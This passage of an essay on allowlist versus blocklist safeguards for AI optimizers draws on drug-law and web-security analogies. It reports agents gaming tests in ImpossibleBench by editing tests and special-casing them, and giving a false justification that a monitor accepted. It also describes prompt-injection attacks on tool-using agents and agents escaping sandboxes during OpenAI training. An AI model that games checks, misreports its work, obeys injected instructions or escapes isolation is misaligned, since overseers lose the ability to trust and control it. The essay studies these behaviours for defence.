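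The experiment supports most of the theory, but not the claim that reward-maximizing behavior is simple because it maximizes reward, since silence is a simple pattern whatever the reward. The harm was also mild, and the evidence comes from a few training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to get much reward.

A stronger penalty is the obvious remedy, but the right strength is hard to find. Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty per token, as developers usually do. It was either too weak to matter once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, or so strong that the agent never learned anything. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar difficulty mathematically. A penalty has to be weak to allow much improvement, but in the case analysed it pulls the model back only after the probability of the best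 answers has fallen exponentially. That result concerns lost ability rather than safety. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that, in experiments on a mathematics model, an extreme penalty discourages all departures alike, including useful ones.

Another option is to make the score cautious, as Trabucco and colleagues did for engineering designs. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that models trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the reward model was trained to be pessimistic, they did better without the penalty. This is good evidence that a cautious score can replace closeness to an imitator for the optimizer tested. A stronger search might still find an answer that the pessimistic model overrates.

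### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty and changing the imitator. Their imitator, which comes from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, keeps every hypothesis about the person that still has enough weight. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person for help.

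Suppose two hypotheses about what a driver will do at an unfamiliar junction are still plausible. Under the first, the driver waits with probability 0.7 and turns left with probability 0.3. Under the second, the driver waits with probability 0.5, turns left with probability 0.4 and turns right with probability 0.1. The imitator takes the lower probability for each action, so it waits with probability 0.5, turns left with probability 0.3 and never turns right. It asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

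If the true description of the driver is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the driver does. An agent then diverges from the driver no more than it diverges from the imitator, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the driver. If the driver would never turn right, the imitator gives turning right zero probability, and the agent can't do it under any finite limit. Designers can make the probability that the true description stays among the plausible hypotheses as high as they want by lowering the threshold for plausibility, but this leads to more requests for help.

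Cohen and colleagues describe the ordinary penalty as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", and theirs as "Don't do anything I might never do". The ordinary version resembles a blocklist. An action stays available, with a penalty, until the evidence rules it out, and the evidence can't rule out much in a new situation. Their version is close to default-deny, since it forbids an action if the person would never take it under even one plausible hypothesis. A KWIK learner follows much the same rule and answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree.

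The word "never" matters because if the person causes a disaster one time in a billion, the imitator may do so too. A KL budget of 10 bits could still let an agent raise that probability to 37%. A limit on the largest ratio between the agent's and the imitator's probabilities would prevent this, so Taylor's measure and the cautious imitator address different weaknesses and could work together.

Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They mention using several models in place of the full set of hypotheses, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. More encouragingly, they show that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help, over all time, is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often.

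*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that works with existing models. It draws an answer from one of several models at random, and is more likely to accept it if the other models were also likely to give it. Suppose there are three models and the designers assume that at least two are safe. The acceptance probability is the average of the two lowest probabilities the models assign to the answer, divided by the average of all three. If a compromised model assigns a dangerous answer a probability of 0.5 and the safe ones assign it 0.001, the method accepts that answer about 0.6% of the times it is drawn. After R failed attempts, the method returns no answer.

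The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the safest models, whichever answers are unsafe. But even harmless language models may overlap very little in what they write, and then the method often refuses. It gives no protection if all the models make the same mistake. One answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, which is 4 bits for R = 15, but repeated use is a problem here too because the leaks add up.

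### Tasks people could not do themselves

Like any allowlist based on human examples, this approach seems to rule out most of what a person couldn't do. A score can guide a system further than examples of human behaviour can, because people could tell, for instance, that a disease had disappeared even if they wouldn't have taken any of the steps that cured it.

The loss is smaller than it first appears, because at each step an agent can choose the best of the things people might do. Suppose a chess player finds the best move one time in four. An agent that always plays it makes only moves the player might have made, yet beats the player easily. However, each move uses 2 bits of the budget, so 40 moves use 80, and the player would produce that whole sequence about once in 10²⁴ games. Getting superhuman results from human steps can therefore use up a budget that covers the whole task. Cohen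 and colleagues accept that their approach limits what a superhuman system could do, and aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives up less optimization. It maximizes reward nearly all the time and hands control to a trusted mentor in unfamiliar situations. Its rewards are always between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a huge loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and a great deal to lose. If its best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over. With L = 999, for example, this happens when the best plan would otherwise earn the maximum reward but has about a 0.2% chance of permanently incurring the loss.

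The agent also lets mentors take over at random, less and less often, so that it can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that in the long run it does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that any sufficiently simple kind of event that has never happened before will first happen under a mentor's control, not the agent's. This protects against novel disasters with a short description, such as the first time anyone disables a certain alarm, but not against a harm that takes a long description to distinguish from what the mentors have already done. The agent is also an idealization that nobody can compute exactly.

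In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in a world where some mistakes are permanent. They prove that both the agent's average shortfall in reward and the share of steps on which it asks for help tend to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations. Frequent requests for help can therefore be temporary. The agent learns to ask less often by applying the mentor's advice to similar situations, so it needs a measure of similarity under which advice that is safe in one situation is also safe in similar ones.

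## Exceptions, growing lists and workarounds in practice

When an agent asks for help, each "yes" adds something to the permitted region, A. Any useful allowlist has to grow like this, because people's needs change and the first set of examples never covers all of them. The objection is that this growth brings back the cycle of patching. The owner adds an exception each time the allowlist blocks something useful, just as the cleaning robot's owner added a rule each time the robot broke a vase.

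However, an allowlist prevents the system from using a new plan until someone has added it, so people have a chance to examine the plan first. A blocklist leaves a bad plan available until someone notices it and patches the list.

This reply is right about any single exception, but it is weaker for a long series of them. Each exception makes A larger, so an allowlist can only gain false positives as it grows, whereas a blocklist loses them because each correct patch makes A smaller. If each approval independently has a 1% chance of being a mistake, a list with 100 exceptions has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake.

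Even that 1% is too optimistic if the optimizer chooses what to request. Suppose reviewers fail to recognize one harmful request in 20. If requests came from ordinary work and one in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers would approve a harmful one about once in 20,000 requests. But an optimizer requests whatever would raise its score most. If the highest-scoring plans outside A are all harmful, it gets one approved after about 20 requests on average, without having to deceive anyone. When reviewers reject its best plan, it submits the next best, so their refusals work like a blocklist and the cycle of patching continues through its requests.

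Reviewers also tire, and someone who has just approved several hundred routine requests will probably read the next one less carefully. The default still helps a little, because an unanswered request counts as refused. But a person waiting for the system to finish a task has a reason to approve the request.

### Flagging unusual steps

Yudkowsky's proposal to flag unusual steps could keep the number of requests down. In Arbital, he distinguishes between making a plan that has few or no unusual steps and making a plan first, then reporting its unusual steps. A system could combine the two:

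1. It looks for a plan whose steps all resemble approved ones.
2. If an unusual plan is better in some important way, it picks out the step that makes the plan unusual.
3. It shows the user that step and waits for an answer before acting.
4. It does the same if it expects an unusual result, even when all the steps are ordinary.

KWIK learning treats uncertain labels in a similar way, and minimax-regret querying could help the system choose which question to ask.

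Checking one step is much easier than checking a long plan, but the user sees only the steps the system flags as unusual. In the plan that leaked a confidential file, every step was routine, so the system would have flagged nothing. The user may also be unable to judge a flagged step. For example, few people could tell whether a nanomachine for making burritos is safe.

Yudkowsky suggests that the programmers in the happiness story might learn of the heroin plan through a check of this kind, but each of their objections rules out only one kind of plan. He says the story might not end in disaster if the system kept checking every novel plan, hid nothing, and let the programmers change its goals, but adds that Arbital's readers "wouldn't want to rely on this".

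Flagging improves on that check in one respect, because the user doesn't have to think of an objection. A flagged step waits until the user agrees to it. This protects against plans the user doesn't understand, as long as the user treats not understanding as a reason to refuse.

### A law that permitted only approved drugs

Drug laws test both defaults, with people doing the search. Producers of synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made drugs with effects like those of cannabis, behaved much like the system in the happiness story. The review *Novel Psychoactive Substances* reports that when governments banned single compounds, slightly altered versions replaced them almost immediately. According to the review, controls on whole classes of substances would probably end this. In Switzerland, however, new derivatives have outpaced regulation since the country classified synthetic cannabinoids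 as narcotics in 2023, according to *Clinical Approach to Acute Recreational Drug Intoxication in the Emergency Setting*.

Before 2013, New Zealand used the opposite default, under which a substance was generally legal unless the government had classified it as a controlled drug or regulated it as a medicine. Classifying a drug could take up to two years after experts recommended it. From August 2011, officials could also ban a substance temporarily while experts assessed it, and they banned 22 compounds this way in two years. Even so, 200 to 300 unregulated products were still on the market by 2013.

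New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act came into force in July 2013. It banned every psychoactive product that other laws didn't already cover, unless the producer could show that it posed no more than a low risk of harm. A producer therefore gained nothing by altering a banned molecule, since the law banned the new one too.

The rules for testing products were not ready, so the government gave interim approval to products that had been on sale for at least three months without raising safety concerns. Officials expected demand to continue and feared that an empty list would create a black market. But this was the test a blocklist uses, because a product passed if nobody had reported serious harm from it, without anyone having to show that it was safe.

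According to the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2014), the Act stopped the stream of substitutes on the legal market. No new product reached that market in the months after the Act came into force, and the number of shops selling these products fell from 3,000–4,000 to 149. But regulators had to withdraw 12 approved products after reports of seizures, psychotic episodes and other harms, leaving 35. Many other reports mentioned only "synthetic cannabis", and regulators could not withdraw a product without evidence against that specific product. Meanwhile, customers had bought about 3.5 million packets.

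In May 2014, the *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act 2014* revoked every interim approval and ordered a recall. After public protests against animal testing, the Act also stopped the expert committee from using animal tests to support a product's approval, though the committee could still use them as evidence against it. There was no adequate alternative to these tests, so in effect the committee could not approve anything.

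The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018) reports that there were still no approved products by December 2018. Nobody had applied for a licence to manufacture or sell one. An empty list satisfies premise 3 of the argument for default-deny, but this one failed to provide the safer drugs it was supposed to offer.

Demand moved to the illegal market. Police and customs made 206 seizures of synthetic cannabinoids in 2015 and 501 in 2017, although the total weight seized went up and down. Convictions under the Act rose from 7 in 2013 to 172 in 2017. The coroner was investigating 40 to 45 deaths provisionally linked to psychoactive substances. The ministry concluded that the Act had driven the market underground, where officials could hardly monitor it.

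These figures don't show that drug-by-drug bans would have done better. Seizures and convictions depend partly on how hard the authorities look, and there is no record of what would have happened under the old law. The period with interim approvals was also short. The Act seems to have stopped substitution by sellers who obeyed it, but it had much less effect on people willing to break it.

That matters for AI because premise 4 requires the search to choose only from A. A drug seller can ignore the law and risk a conviction, but an AI system can't ignore a filter that covers all its actions, so AI has no equivalent of the black market unless the system finds a way around the filter. But if the allowlist is empty, the system's owners might turn the filter off and get what they want without it, much as New Zealand's drug users turned to the black market.

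### Lists of trusted websites

Web browsers enforce rules much more consistently than police can, so they are a better test of what happens to the lists themselves. In a common attack on websites, an attacker inserts code into a page so that it runs in visitors' browsers. As a second line of defence, a site can send the browser a Content Security Policy, which lists the places the page may load code from. The browser should then block code from anywhere else.

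*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) examined 26,011 distinct policies from a Google index of about 100 billion pages. Of these, 22,425 were active policies for restricting code, and about 95% of them gave no effective protection. About 88% made a very broad exception that let code written directly into the page run, including an attacker's, and many failed for this reason. The researchers suggest that many sites would have had to rewrite large parts of their pages to remove the exception.

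Lists of permitted sites often failed too. In 79% of the 22,425 policies, the list included at least one site that an attacker could misuse to run code. Even among the 2,437 strictest policies, which had no such broad exceptions, 42% had an unsafe entry. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers used automated checks and looked for only a few kinds of weakness.

Many of the unsafe entries were respectable sites. Of the 15 domains that appeared most often on the lists, 14 had features an attacker could misuse. These features were usually harmless on their own and became dangerous only when another site's policy allowed everything on the domain, so the people who ran the domains had no reason to remove them. A reviewer could have correctly judged that a domain belonged to a trustworthy company and still been wrong to approve it.

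Longer lists failed more often. Very short ones were quite safe, but among policies with 12 entries, the median, the researchers could bypass 94.8%. The failures were concentrated in popular domains, and ten of these were enough to bypass 68% of all the policies. If entries had failed independently, a 22% chance of failure for each would have produced the 94.8% rate. Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that maintaining a secure list is infeasible in practice for a complex application.

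In this study, an outside attacker looks for a weak entry after the site's owner has chosen the list. An optimizer that could also request new entries would have an easier task. But the designers of an AI system may have more control over what they permit than the site's owner, who can't inspect everything on other companies' domains.

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommend narrowing default-deny rather than returning to blocklists. Each time a page loads, it marks its own code with a random, single-use token that an attacker can't guess in advance, and the browser runs only code that carries the token. An approval therefore covers a specific piece of code rather than a whole domain. To make this practical, they also let approved code pass its approval on to other code it loads. The permitted set can still grow without a review, but only through code the developers already trust.

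### Instructions and access

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studies workarounds that AI agents find through their own search. The researchers gave agents programming tasks, each with a written description and a set of tests that had been changed to contradict it. For example, one test required a program to count three numbers where the description implied two. The researchers told the agents to follow the description, so a program that passed every test had to involve some kind of cheating.

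The effect of instructions varied widely. On a set of 103 short problems, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time even with looser instructions not to change the tests. With stricter instructions to stop and explain if a test was wrong, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and another OpenAI model, o3, 33%. But on 349 tasks from larger software projects, the stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

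The ban on changing the tests also failed to rule out neighbouring strategies. Some agents wrote programs that recognized a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. Others wrote programs that counted how often a test had called them, so that they could return a different answer for the same input the second time. Agents also redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded. The OpenAI models GPT-5 and o3 used a wide mix of these methods, whereas the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests.

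Removing access to the tests worked better than strict instructions on the larger tasks. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, their performance on ordinary tasks recovered. Read-only access prevented the most direct kind of cheating, editing the tests, which helped a lot with Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still cheat in other ways.

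These results are good evidence for enforcing a rule outside the model, but weaker evidence for default-deny. Read-only access is a well-enforced ban on a single action, and agents could still use the neighbouring strategies. Hiding the tests worked because it removed information that nearly all of these strategies needed. The designers could do this only because they knew which information mattered.

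Zhong and colleagues also let agents flag an error in their task by asking for a human. On the larger tasks, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. So some agents will report an obstacle instead of working around it when reporting is easy. But asking for a human ended the task, so nobody had to review a request for more permissions.

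A related test suggests that reviewing such requests would be harder. The researchers had language models check records of the agents' work for cheating. The models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42–65% on the larger tasks. One task was to stop using some outdated settings. The agent made the program prefer an outdated setting because the altered test required it, and described this as backward compatibility. The reviewing model accepted the explanation. An agent requesting an exception could offer an equally plausible reason.

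The agents in these experiments were models from 2025 or earlier. More capable ones generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Later models may find more ways around a restriction, but more capable models aren't always more inclined to look for them.

### Permissions for tools

Default-deny is already available for the tools that AI agents use, such as email and file storage. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that blocks any tool use unless a rule permits it. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more about the task. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether a change would permit anything the old rules refused. If it would, the change needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect immediately.

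Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The email contains instructions to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. Expanding the agent's permissions to include reading messages and posting on Slack requires approval. Once the agent finds the user's account name, the rules automatically narrow to allow posting only to that account. One of the messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but the attack fails because no rule permits it to send email.

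Progent lowered the success rate of such attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% in a set of tests called AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% in another called ASB. The agents remained about as useful as before. These rates are for a careless user who approves every expansion. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, none of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded.

Only 6% of the proposed changes in AgentDojo were expansions, which is encouraging because reviewers could ignore the other 94%. But that percentage doesn't show how many decisions a person would face each day, and the tests did not examine whether people stay careful after months of approving requests. The agent also had no goal of its own that extra permissions would serve. An agent with such a goal could choose what to read and where to look so that its task seemed to require more permissions.

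Some attacks still succeeded in ASB, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to recognize these tools without knowing in advance which ones to trust. The researchers could reduce the success rate to zero by adding rules based on that kind of knowledge.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent's dependence on correct and complete rules, which people easily get wrong when writing them by hand. It also warns that malicious text in a tool's output may cause an update that loosens the rules. The logical check detects any such loosening, but whoever approves the update must still judge whether the loosening is reasonable.

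Progent protects an honest user from an outside attacker who controls some of what the agent reads. It does not cover attacks that use only the permissions a task requires. For instance, an agent that shops for its user needs permission to buy things, and an attacker may trick it into choosing the attacker's product from several valid ones. An agent with a bad goal could misuse the same permission without any attacker.

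CaMeL, the 2025 design that records where data come from, also separates planning from reading. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the language model that writes the plan receives only the user's request. Another model extracts information from untrusted material such as emails but can't give the planner instructions. CaMeL allows or denies each tool call using rules about where the data came from and who may read them.

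This strict separation makes it hard for an email to change the plan, but it probably also makes some legitimate tasks harder. In the example above, the agent had to read an email to find out what the user wanted it to do. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes to an agent's internal design and affects its usefulness. CaMeL also relies on the planner to write a reasonable plan. If the planner were an optimizer looking for a harmful plan, the separation would not help, and only the rules on individual actions could stop it.

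### Internet access during training

AI companies also have to restrain their own agents' search. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluator METR.

OpenAI responded by pausing all runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed its workloads one by one to determine which were safe. This is close to an ideal allowlist, in which someone examines every addition before the system can use it. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards involved great cost and delayed its research.

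Some of the exceptions turned out to be unsafe. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept some connections for measuring performance, keeping logs and checking identities. When OpenAI told AI agents to search these services for weaknesses, the agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost all of them. Like the entries on websites' lists, these connections had ordinary uses but became dangerous when something searched them for a way out.

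In late September, OpenAI paused frontier training after an agent in a supposedly offline environment reached an outside chatbot. Training resumed on October 1 under a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models without live internet access. The rule removes a category of exceptions, so reviewers no longer have to decide which live connections are safe.

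OpenAI recovered some of the lost usefulness by giving agents a stored copy of web material. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. But the agents that tested the new restrictions still found ways to escape the virtual machines that isolated them, and OpenAI had to fix those flaws too. OpenAI therefore also monitors its models. It plans to keep the ban on live access until better safeguards justify broader access, but Engadget notes that it has not said what those safeguards would be.
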